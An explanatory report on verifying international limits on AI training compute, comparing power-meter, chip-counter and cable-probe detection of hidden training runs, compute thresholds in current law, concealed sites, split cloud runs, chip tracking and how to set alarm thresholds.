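Kimpson and colleagues studied that rhythm in a simulated data centre. One large job accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The verifier had five minutes of readings from a meter on the building and had to decide whether the large job was training or inference.

A steady cycle would be easy to find because it appears as a sharp line in the power spectrum, which shows how strongly power varies at each frequency. But the rhythm of real training drifts. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so an overheating chip or a congested network link can change the rhythm of the whole run for seconds or hours. A test that looks for a line at a fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 59% when the rhythm typically wandered by 0.1 Hz and 23% when it wandered by 0.4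 Hz.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, which follows a line as it moves. It works in four steps.

1. Divide the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. Calculate the contrast of each frequency, which is the natural logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that frame.
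4. Consider every path that picks one frequency per frame, and find the path with the best score.

The score of the best path is

*V* = (1 ÷ *N*) × max [ Σ *L*(*k*ⱼ, *j*) − λ × Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁| ]

Here *N* is the number of frames, *k*ⱼ is the path's frequency in frame *j*, and *L* is the contrast at that frame and frequency. The second sum is the total number of frequency steps the path takes between frames, and λ, which the researchers set to 1, is the penalty per step. The score is therefore the average contrast along the path minus a penalty for changes in frequency.

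A training run has a strong line that changes frequency slowly, so a path can follow it with only small penalties. Inference can also produce large variations in power, but in the simulation they jump between frequencies, and a path that follows them loses more in penalties than it gains. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the alarm threshold was about 0.91. A perfectly steady line would exceed this threshold if it were more than about 2.5 times the median, since *e*^0.91 ≈ 2.5.

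The tracker found every training run when the rhythm wandered by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% at the largest drift tested. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 32% with one-second averages, which blend the high and low parts of a one-second cycle. Cheerla notes that grid operators already have recorders that report 30 or 60 times a second, which is fast enough.

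The tracker detected at least 95% of disguised runs at 43 of the 46 settings tested, which covered eight kinds of disguise. Only one approach regularly evaded it. Kimpson and colleagues tested two versions of that approach, and neither slowed the chips down, but both made the model learn less from the same amount of computation.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows that escaped detection | 55% | 73% |
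| Extra compute needed for the same result | 267% | 93%, or 81% after tuning |
| Runs caught within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within a day | All, within six hours | 87% |

A verifier who watches for a whole day can combine evidence from many windows, which is how the tracker caught most of the runs that usually escaped detection. The false-alarm rate for these day-long tests was about 0.1% per run. But 25 of the 200 runs that used the second version left too little evidence for this test to catch them, however long it continued.

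The study reports that hiding training takes 93–267% more compute, but a well-informed operator would need only 93% more, because the version that uses less extra compute also hides better. In the earlier example, 100,000 H100s took 29 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. With 93% more compute, the run would take 56 days. A state with a strong reason to cheat might accept that delay, though a company racing its competitors might not. The study also measured the extra compute on a tiny model, with 30 million parameters and 400 million tokens of training text, so the figure may be different for a frontier model.

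### How the three studies compare

| | Chip counters | Cable probe | Building meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
| Signal | Nine readings, once a second | Current, ten million samples a second | Power, at least two samples a second |
| Owner of the sensor | Operator | Verifier | Verifier |
| Scale | One to eight chips | One chip | A data centre |
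| Data | Real | Real | Simulated |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false positives | 97% accuracy | At least 96% detection, 1% false alarms |
| Hardest disguise | 43% caught | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with the added rule | 27% of five-minute windows caught, 87% of runs within a day |
| Cost of disguise | No figure | 28–69% lower training speed | 93–267% more compute |

The methods can't be ranked by their rates for the hardest disguises, because each team chose its own disguises and used recordings of a different length. Gargiulo and Kulp compare their results with the counter study, but they give its average against unseen disguises as 98.2% when it is actually 92.2%.

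The instruments also respond to different features of training. A counter read once a second is too slow to follow a one-second cycle, so its classifier depends on slower changes and on readings such as memory use. The probe detects the optimiser update, and the building meter detects the shared rhythm. An operator who removed one sign might leave the others. Combining the instruments should therefore make training harder to hide, if the verifier can trust the counters, but the studies didn't test any single disguise against all three.

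### Permitted work that looks like training

The building meter responds to a rhythm that work other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues built three more elaborate classifiers and tested them on five loads that did not train a model, including a non-AI program running in a regular loop and inference requests arriving at a steady rhythm. Each classifier mislabelled at least 97% of the recordings of every load as training.

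Better software can't fully solve this problem. One of the five loads carried out every step of training and then threw away the result, so its power use was identical to that of real training. A secret trainer would have no reason to run such a program, but an honest operator may run other work that uses power in a regular pattern. An alarm from this meter therefore means only that something at the site uses power in the same rhythm as training.

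Real measurements suggest that inference can be rhythmic too. Wang and colleagues found that when a server handles a fixed number of requests of similar length, many finish together and new ones replace them together, so the server's power rises and falls at regular intervals. If many servers did this out of step, their power swings would partly cancel out, but large batch jobs might keep them in step. The simulated inference had no such shared rhythm, so the false-alarm rate may be higher than 1% at some data centres.

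Chips also have their own rhythms. Kimpson and colleagues measured a swing of 0.31–0.45 Hz from an A100's power controller. This should matter less in a large building, because the controllers work independently. The combined swing of *N* chips out of step grows roughly with the square root of *N*, while the swing from training grows with *N* because the chips move together. With 100,000 chips, the controllers' rhythm would be about 316 times weaker relative to training than it is on one chip.

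A verifier could list such rhythms for each site and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their instruments. But the 0.40 Hz cycle that Dominion recorded falls within the range of the A100's controller. A verifier who ignored that range would miss real work with the same rhythm, and an operator who knew the list could hide work by running it at a listed rhythm.

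An agreement may allow some training, such as small runs or fine-tuning. The tracker will detect these too, but their rhythm doesn't show how much compute they use.

### Smoothing for the electricity grid

Power smoothing is a more serious threat to the building meter, because operators have good reasons to install it even when they aren't hiding training. Large, regular swings in power draw can damage equipment and destabilise the grid. Cheerla reports that Southern Company, a utility in the south-eastern United States, limits a site's swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. That range includes every frequency the tracker searches.

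The effect of such a limit depends on the size of the site. The example cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 138 megawatts, so a 30% drop during communication, as in the simulation, would be a swing of about 40 megawatts. The operator would have to remove between half and three-quarters of that swing, depending on how the utility measures it. At a one-gigawatt site, the operator would have to remove more than 90%. In the simulation, detection hardly fell when the building's power system removed half of the swing near the training rhythm, but it fell to between 45% and 63% when the system removed 90% or more in the middle of the search range.

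Equipment for smoothing a data center's power draw is no longer experimental. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes energy storage inside server racks as "technically mature and effective". The prototype in *EasyRider* spreads sudden changes in a rack's power over 30 seconds or more. NVIDIA has built smoothing into its GB200 chips, which can limit how fast their power draw changes and keep it above a set minimum.

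The best evidence from a real site comes from Meta's 150-megawatt data centre with 83,000 GB200s, described in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026). Training there caused large power swings across the whole site, which confirms that the rhythm exists at full scale. Meta then installed software that gives the chips extra work whenever their power would otherwise drop. Ardestani and colleagues report that it "completely mitigated" the swings and slowed training by less than 3%.

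That is far less than 93% more compute, and the operator accepts it for a legitimate purpose. It is still uncertain whether this kind of smoothing would defeat the tracker. Kimpson and colleagues simulated an operator who raised power during the quiet phase, and the tracker detected every run. The power monitoring that Ardestani and colleagues describe takes at most one reading a second. If their result comes from that system, a faster meter might still detect a faint cycle.

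Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough energy store would erase the signal, and they suggest placing a second meter between the store and the chips. A meter on the store itself would also work, because the store has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Neither meter would help with Meta's method, which makes the chips themselves draw steady power. The verifier would then need other evidence, such as counters or network taps, or an agreement requiring operators to declare any smoothing and switch it off for short tests.

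### Large clusters, looser timing and reinforcement learning

Results from single chips don't show how strong the rhythm would be in a full cluster. Kimpson and colleagues found that training on a single A100 changed its power draw by only about 0.4% per cycle, because the chip had no others to wait for. The drops of 30% to 80% appear when many chips stop together. A site running several jobs may have a weaker rhythm than a site with one large run. In *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026), starting the jobs at random times reduced the mean square of the power swings between 0.2 and 2 Hz by about two-thirds.

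The rhythm may also be too slow for the tracker. A cycle as long as Llama 3's six-second training step would repeat at about 0.17 Hz, below the tracker's lower limit of 0.3 Hz. The verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames, but would then notice changes in the rhythm more slowly.

Asynchronous training, in which chips don't all wait for one another, is a harder case. Kimpson and colleagues designed the tracker for synchronous runs and excluded asynchronous runs from their main results. In a side test, their three additional classifiers caught 47%, 59% and 100% of the recordings of one simulated asynchronous run. The classifier that caught all of them may have an advantage here, but one simulated run is too little evidence.

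Reinforcement learning is the most important gap. Developers now use it widely to improve reasoning. The model generates answers, which are scored and used to adjust its parameters. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one update combines generating responses, running further forward calculations, the training itself and transferring the new parameters. After the main stage of training, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 32B, an open model, took 17 times as much energy to train as the instruction-following version, largely because of all the generated answers.

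Generating those answers is the same kind of computation as serving users, so a monitor that classifies each short window separately could label most of a reinforcement-learning run as inference. It might still detect the parameter updates, but a verifier who counted only those would greatly underestimate the run's total compute. None of the three studies tested ordinary reinforcement learning.

### The missing measurements

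Researchers most need a recording from a fast external meter during a real training run on thousands of chips, with the chips' own counters running at the same time. If the operator switched power smoothing on and off during the run, the recording would also show whether the rhythm remains detectable with smoothing on. If it disappeared completely, that would rule out using the building meter to detect training at sites with smoothing. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on several chips with an external meter, but don't yet have the equipment.

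Testing for false alarms requires different data, namely weeks of readings from a large site that only serves users. Utilities and companies treat such readings as confidential, and Cheerla found that almost all simulations of these power swings use load profiles that are invented or derived from chip readings. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) offers a partial substitute by combining measurements of individual servers into the power profile of a whole site running inference. The median error in total energy is below 5% for most set-ups. Researchers could test the tracker on these profiles without waiting for access to a data centre.

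A proposed Open Compute Verification Observatory would collect real data by having publicly funded computing centres publish readings from their AI work, with labels showing what each job was. Public projects that train open models work at large scale and can publish these labels. Frontier companies probably won't publish them, and most independent researchers have only a few chips. The proposed starting point is Switzerland, where researchers have trained Apertus, a model with published parameters and training data, on the Alps supercomputer, which has more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips.

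The observatory would begin with the chips' own counters, because they are already available, and add current probes, power meters and network taps later. This order should be reversed for the building meter, since counters read once a second can't record the rhythm the tracker needs. Alps's GH200 chips are older than the GB200, in which NVIDIA introduced its smoothing features, so Alps could provide a baseline without smoothing but would not show how well a meter works on newer chips.

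Participation would be voluntary, so the observatory would mostly monitor organisations that nobody suspects. A company might cite its membership as a reason to avoid real inspections. But the observatory's purpose is to test instruments, which only requires operators who label their work honestly. The proposal also invites outside teams to try to defeat the monitors. If they tested the same disguises against counters, probes and a building meter at once, on a cluster of this size, they could measure how much harder it is to hide from all three than from any one.

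## How large a hidden run must be caught, and where could it hide?

A verifier that can recognise training still needs to know how much undeclared training matters and how soon it must be detected. Nuclear inspectors have fixed answers to both questions. The IAEA calls the amount a significant quantity, roughly how much nuclear material a state needs before inspectors can no longer rule out a bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

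The deadline for detecting a diversion depends on the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) gives the corresponding detection goals as one month, three months and one year.

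These numbers are less certain than they seem. An advisory group proposed the original figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines. Cochran thinks the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high, because a skilled team could make a small bomb from one kilogram of plutonium. He also objects to the figure of a month, because a state could shape the metal in less time and diplomacy would need longer to stop it.

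### From kilograms to FLOP

For compute, the obvious equivalent of a significant quantity is a number of FLOP, and the equivalent of conversion time is the length of the training run. The IAEA also distinguishes between abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity all at once, and protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up.

Suppose a declared site with 100,000 H100s stops serving users and starts training. At the 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip assumed earlier, it reaches 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and 10^26 in 29 days. A monthly check might therefore be just enough for a limit of 10^26. With a limit of 10^24, an alarm the next morning would come after the run had passed the limit, and other states could only respond to a model that already exists. Diverting a small share of the site's compute over a long period is slower but can also add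 up to a large run. In the earlier accounting example, the unexplained 1% of such a site's compute came to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year.

What a violator starts with matters in both nuclear and AI verification. The IAEA allows more time to detect diversion of low-enriched uranium because a state would have to enrich it further before it could make a bomb. Similarly, MIRI's draft treaty limits training of a new model to 10^24 FLOP, but further training of a model that predates the agreement to only 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so a violator need not train a model from scratch.

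The analogy is imperfect because physicists can calculate how much plutonium a bomb needs, even if they disagree about the designer's skill, whereas nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and they chose 10^24 mainly to leave a safety margin. The amount of compute needed also falls as training methods improve.

### The limits already written down

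| Rule | Compute threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer reports the run to the government |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The developer must evaluate the model's safety and test it against deliberate misuse |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | The developer must publish safety information and report incidents |
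| MIRI's draft treaty (2025) | 10^22 FLOP | Inspectors must approve and monitor the run |
| MIRI's draft treaty (2025) | 10^23 FLOP for further training of older models, 10^24 for new ones | The run is illegal |

New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

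The draft treaty has a different purpose from the laws, as well as a different threshold. The laws require paperwork and testing for large models, but a developer that complies can train as large a model as it likes. The treaty prohibits large runs, so a state that wants one has a reason to hide it.

Other proposed treaties would set the limit much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a compute limit. One would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27. The two with the highest limit also cap the speed of a cluster, one at 10^19 FLOP per second and the other at 10^20, which is about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at rated speed. A speed cap helps a verifier because inspectors can check it by counting chips, even idle ones.

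The rules also differ in what they count. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 adds the compute for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to that of the original run. A recital in the EU's Act suggests also counting the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. The draft treaty counts 16-bit equivalents or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so an operator can't lower its total by switching to 8-bit numbers.

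### Can a fixed number last?

Critics say any fixed threshold soon goes out of date. The compute needed to reach a given capability is usually estimated to fall about threefold each year. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) still uses that rate for the main stage of training. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now will take 10^25 in about two years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

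Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a regulatory threshold gives the largest companies a reason to use fewer operations, which start-ups, universities and most Chinese companies already work hard to do because they are short of chips. Heim and Koessler answered in 2024 that, with a given algorithm, a developer can't cut compute without getting a worse model. Better algorithms do reduce the compute needed, but Heim and Koessler regarded this as ordinary progress, not evasion. This answers the charge that thresholds are easy to evade, though it also means that they become outdated as algorithms improve.

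Even if the law counts every operation, a single compute total understates what a model can do if it was trained to reason through problems after the main stage of training. OpenAI's o1 was an early model trained to reason before answering. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, this reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's main training, yet o1 did substantially better than GPT-4o on hard science and mathematics questions. Spending the same compute on more of the main training would have brought negligible gains.

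Heim and Koessler would count only the main stage of training, arguing in part that developers repeat the later stages many times for each model. But reinforcement learning has since come to use too much compute to leave out. SB 53's broader definition therefore seems better, though it gives a verifier more work because the later stages can happen months afterwards, on different chips and sometimes at a different company.

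None of these definitions includes the compute used to run a finished model. Rahman notes that a developer can use more compute for inference to get much the same effect as a larger training run. Scher and colleagues' treaty is meant to take effect before anyone trains a model that could do catastrophic harm. They accept that if such a model already existed, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures.

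Defenders of thresholds mostly agree that compute is a crude measure. Heim and Koessler explain that compute predicts a model's error, error predicts its capabilities, and capabilities predict its risk, with some accuracy lost at each step. They also value a compute threshold because it spares small companies. In 2024 they estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, too much for nearly every start-up and university. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a reply to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, likewise calls thresholds the best tool for reducing the burden of regulation. Newsom had questioned the approach in 2024, but a year later he signed SB 53, which has a threshold of 10^26 operations.

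The other defence is to change the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year and may recommend updates, according to the National Law Review. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately for 30 days if waiting would create a security risk. Keeping the change after that would require approval from both the United States and China. The IAEA's experience suggests that changing a threshold may be difficult, since the 2022 edition of its glossary still lists 8 kilograms for plutonium.

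How much a threshold's ageing matters depends on what the threshold does. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. If that is too many, European officials will have extra paperwork until they raise the threshold. With a ban, by contrast, if the limit stays at 10^24 while methods improve threefold each year, the permitted models become steadily more capable. Lowering the limit means looking for ever smaller clusters. MIRI's treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, which is probably its least popular provision and the hardest to verify.

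### How many chips, and how many months

The instruments in the previous sections monitor sites that the verifier knows about. An operator with an undeclared site avoids them, so the verifier has to know how large a hidden site would need to be. As before, the table uses a speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per H100 and an estimated power draw of about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

| Hidden H100s | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
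|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 9.5 months | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 29 days | 9.5 months | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 2.9 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 138 MW | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

The times could be shorter if training is 8-bit and utilisation is 50%, as Scher and colleagues assume. That is about two and a half times as fast, so 10,000 H100s would reach 10^26 in just under four months.

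Some of these runs are too slow to be worth doing, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods will finish first. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run that makes sense:

*T* = 1 ÷ (*g*H + *g*S + *g*I)

The three terms are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for hardware performance per dollar, training methods and spending. Performance per dollar now grows 1.37-fold a year, methods improve threefold and spending grows 3.5-fold. The terms are therefore 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, and *T* is about 0.37 years, or four and a half months. Rahman estimates that under a treaty like MIRI's, yearly growth would be 6% for hardware, 50% for methods and 3% for spending, which raises *T* to 740 days, or about two years.

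A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 21,000 H100s to finish in four and a half months, but only about 3,900 to finish in 740 days. By slowing progress, a treaty would give a violator time to use a cluster less than a fifth as large. For 10^25 FLOP the number falls from about 2,100 to 390, and for 10^24 from about 210 to 39. A longer run is much harder to see from outside, but riskier in other ways, because staff have more time to talk and inspectors have more time to follow a lead.

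### What would give a hidden site away

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, estimated that without deliberate concealment, outsiders can detect most data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts by their reckoning, and that detection becomes much harder below that size.

The main clue in a satellite image is cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large chillers, but its computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of tall towers beside a small building stands out.

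An operator with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers, which are also common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. An installation of 100 H100s fits into a 12-metre container with the kind of air-conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but of the same equipment, and the host state can refuse them permission to fly.

The 10-megawatt figure relies heavily on one open-source program for recognising data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, the program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to establish a firm lower limit, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better.

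Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for a verifier to check one by one. Above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. A 0.1-megawatt load also looks like that of a mid-sized commercial customer, of which there are millions. The verifier would also need the electricity company's cooperation. A state hiding a site could refuse this, but it couldn't stop a satellite from passing overhead.

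These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think an operator who tried might conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult. They say this part of their analysis is very uncertain.

In the worked example, a cluster of 21,000 H100s is well above the size that satellites can usually detect, but the 3,900 needed for a two-year run would draw only about 5 megawatts. Verifiers therefore can't rely on satellites and power records to expose a violator willing to train slowly, even at the highest threshold now in law, and these methods would hardly help at a threshold of 10^24.

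Records of chip sales offer another way to look for hidden chips. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many more, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. One per cent of that million, or 10,000 chips, could reach 10^26 FLOP in under ten months if they are as fast as H100s.

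Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had matched only about 15% of the total to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites. Knowing the owner helps when a regulator can question the company, but much less when the owner is the state under suspicion.

### Runs split between providers

An operator might also avoid notice by splitting a run between several clusters, none of which looks large. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a bank deposit to stay below a reporting limit. Lennart Heim and co-authors judged in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that a single cloud provider could spot this fairly easily across its own data centres. If the run were split between providers, they would have to pool customer information to detect it, which raises commercial and antitrust problems.

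Seferis and Fist describe how the pooled records could work.

1. Each provider records three things about every job: its total operations, its speed, and how fast the machines exchange data. If all three exceed set limits, the provider labels the job as training. If only one or two do, it labels the job as possible training.
2. The limit for total operations is far below the legal threshold, so that the pieces of a larger run still show up. For a legal threshold of 10^26, Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24.
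3. The providers, or a central body, add up jobs by the same customer that followed one another. They also add up simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data.
4. If the combined total or speed is too high, someone inspects the customer.

The speed limit is meant to make small, slow runs pointless. Seferis and Fist assume that nobody will spend more than about 18 months training a frontier model, so they would set the limit low enough that a run would take at least three years. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the limit would be about 2,600 H100s. The 18-month assumption is sensible for a company in today's market, but under a treaty that slowed progress, a violator could wait longer without falling behind.

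They argue that disguises don't defeat the method, because an operator can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the operations that training needs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* is less confident, because each provider must still be able to recognise training on its own machines. Both positions make sense at different levels of effort. Coarse totals are hard to disguise, but they don't distinguish training from running a busy chatbot. Any customer that kept 1,000 H100s busy for a month would pass 10^24 operations and be counted as possibly training a model. The scheme can catch split runs if regulators are willing to investigate many honest customers.

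The method also depends on identifying the customer, since it adds up jobs under one name, and on the parts of a simultaneous run exchanging enough data for a provider to notice. Seferis and Fist say it would fail if training needed almost no communication between sites. When they wrote, the experiments they knew of on such training had used four servers and models of up to a billion parameters.

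Newer methods have moved closer to that case. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), the sites that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Covenant-72B, which Rahman calls the largest published run of a related type, has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of MIRI's limit and about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP. Seferis and Fist's title calls detection "likely feasible", which still seems fair for large runs on rented chips if cloud companies share their records. But they support this by argument and have not tested the method on real cloud data.

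Operators that own their chips have no cloud provider to keep records. Rahman estimates that, using clusters too small for any proposed treaty to register, $1.6 million of hardware could reach 10^24 FLOP, $31 million could reach 10^25, and $3.8 billion could reach 10^26. The estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from much smaller experiments, by up to 300 times in model size and 250 times in the number of model copies trained in parallel, so the largest is the least certain. They still suggest that the treaty's limit of 16 H100s per unregistered cluster offers little protection at 10^24 FLOP. Ansari considers the spread of this kind of distributed training the strongest argument against compute governance, because it could make frontier runs physically undetectable within a decade.

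### Following the chips instead

Rahman is more hopeful than the simulations might suggest, concluding that monitoring internet traffic would probably fail but that registering chips should work particularly well against scattered clusters. Training across many sites is less efficient, so a violator needs more chips in total and has more of them to account for. Rahman would also limit the memory of unregistered clusters, since a cluster with little memory can't hold a large model. MIRI's draft sets such a limit at 1,280 gigabytes.

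New chips are easier to track. Their supply chain depends on TSMC, three firms that make the fast memory for AI chips, and ASML, the only maker of the required lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered building, and governments could halt production at any factory that refused inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would keep working even if the compute threshold fell, at least until someone could build a secret chip factory.

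Chips already in use are harder to track. Under MIRI's draft, states would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and move it into a declared facility. They would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Some violations would take less time than the gap between updates, since 10,000 H100s could pass 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. Inspectors would therefore have to visit or watch the declared facilities between updates, mainly to check that no chips leave.

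A chip could instead report its location by signing replies to servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds of the server's request is at most 300 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without copying the chip's secret key.

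This is precise enough to show which country a chip is in, but not which building. It can't prove that a chip is idle or doing permitted work. Rahman thinks it would still make scattered training very difficult if most chips had it, because a large group of chips that stopped responding would be a warning. Another proposal would give each chip a licence that expires unless the authorities renew it, so a chip that disappeared would eventually stop working.

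The US Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would give the government 180 days after enactment to require location checks on export-controlled advanced chips before they are exported. The bill is meant to catch smuggling, so it would help to show whether exported chips had gone to the wrong country, but a rival state would learn nothing from it about chips that never left the United States.

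Location checks on existing chips would also need a software update, which an owner with something to hide could refuse to install. Scher and colleagues expect protections strong enough for use between states to take another two to five years to develop, plus one or two more to fit to chips that inspectors already track. Until then, verifiers would have to rely on the physical inspections that Scher and Thiergart recommend.

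## Where should the alarm threshold be set?

Raising a monitor's alarm threshold reduces false alarms but lets more violations through. Engineers can measure this tradeoff, but they can't determine the best setting from it alone, because that also depends on how common violations are and how harmful each kind of error is.

### Why most alarms can be false

The classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* flags 98.9% of training windows and 3.06% of other windows. Suppose a regulator uses it on a million observations, of which 1 in 1,000 is a violation.

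- The 1,000 violations produce about 989 alarms.
- The 999,000 permitted observations produce about 30,570 alarms.

Only 989 of the 31,559 alarms are real, or about 3%. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97.4% of flagged windows were training. The two figures differ because more than half of their test windows came from training runs, which left far fewer permitted windows to cause false alarms. The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption. The true rate is unknown and could be much lower under a treaty that most operators obey.

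The same calculation takes one line if it uses odds:

odds that an alarm is real = odds of a violation beforehand × detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate

Here the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate is about 32, so one alarm raises the odds of a violation from 1:999 to 32:999. A second alarm from an independent instrument of the same quality would raise them to about even. A second alarm from the same instrument adds much less, because whatever caused a false alarm the first time would probably cause another. The classifier caught the hardest disguise only 43% of the time, so an alarm multiplies the odds of that kind of violation by 14 instead of 32.

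The classifier's output needs the same correction. Rahman and Tajdari describe it as a calibrated probability of training, but the calibration depends on how common training is. If an output of 97% is correct when half of all observations are training, the same output would mean a probability of about 3% when only 1 observation in 1,000 is training.

### Whose mistakes cost more

If *p* is the probability of a violation given the evidence, a verifier keeps its expected costs lowest by raising an alarm whenever

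*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed violation

A regulator that thinks a missed violation is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should investigate any case with more than a 0.1% probability of being a violation, and accept that most of its alarms will be false. A cloud provider might consider the two mistakes equally bad, since it could lose a customer by making a false accusation. It should then wait until the probability passes 50%.

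Under a treaty, the verifier decides how sensitive a monitor it wants, but the host state bears much of the burden of false alarms. If an alarm entitles the verifier to ask questions or visit, the host may suspect that its rival wants a sensitive monitor as a pretext for spying. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an AI pause as a game between a leading country and a follower, in which the burden of verification each country will accept depends on how much better off it would be cooperating than racing. False alarms add to that burden, so a threshold low enough to reassure one government may drive the other out of the agreement.

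The burden of a low threshold also depends on what follows an alarm. Parties can accept a much lower threshold if the verifier starts by requesting a log file than if it starts by sending inspectors.

### From five-minute windows to whole days

The building meter has a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, so each site would have about 2.9 false alarms a day, and 100 sites would have 288. The day-long test that Kimpson and colleagues used to catch disguised runs has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so each site would have about one false alarm every three years, and 100 sites would together have one every ten days.

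The test works in four steps.

1. Compare the window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows of permitted work. The share that score at least as high is *p*, so a small *p* means an unusual window.
2. Convert *p* into a multiplier, *e* = 1 ÷ (2√*p*).
3. Multiply together the values of *e* from successive windows.
4. Raise an alarm if the product passes 1,000.

An ordinary window with a *p* of 0.5 multiplies the product by 0.71, which lowers it, while a window with a *p* of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. A window that outscores all 5,000 simulated ones multiplies it by about 35, so two of those in a row are enough for an alarm. The multiplier averages 1 for permitted work, so by Ville's inequality such work has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever pushing the product past 1,000, however long the verifier watches.

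Kimpson and colleagues checked this on 2,000 simulated days of permitted work and got three false alarms, a rate of 0.15%. The 95% interval runs from 0.05% to 0.44%, or from one false alarm per site every five and a half years to one every seven and a half months.

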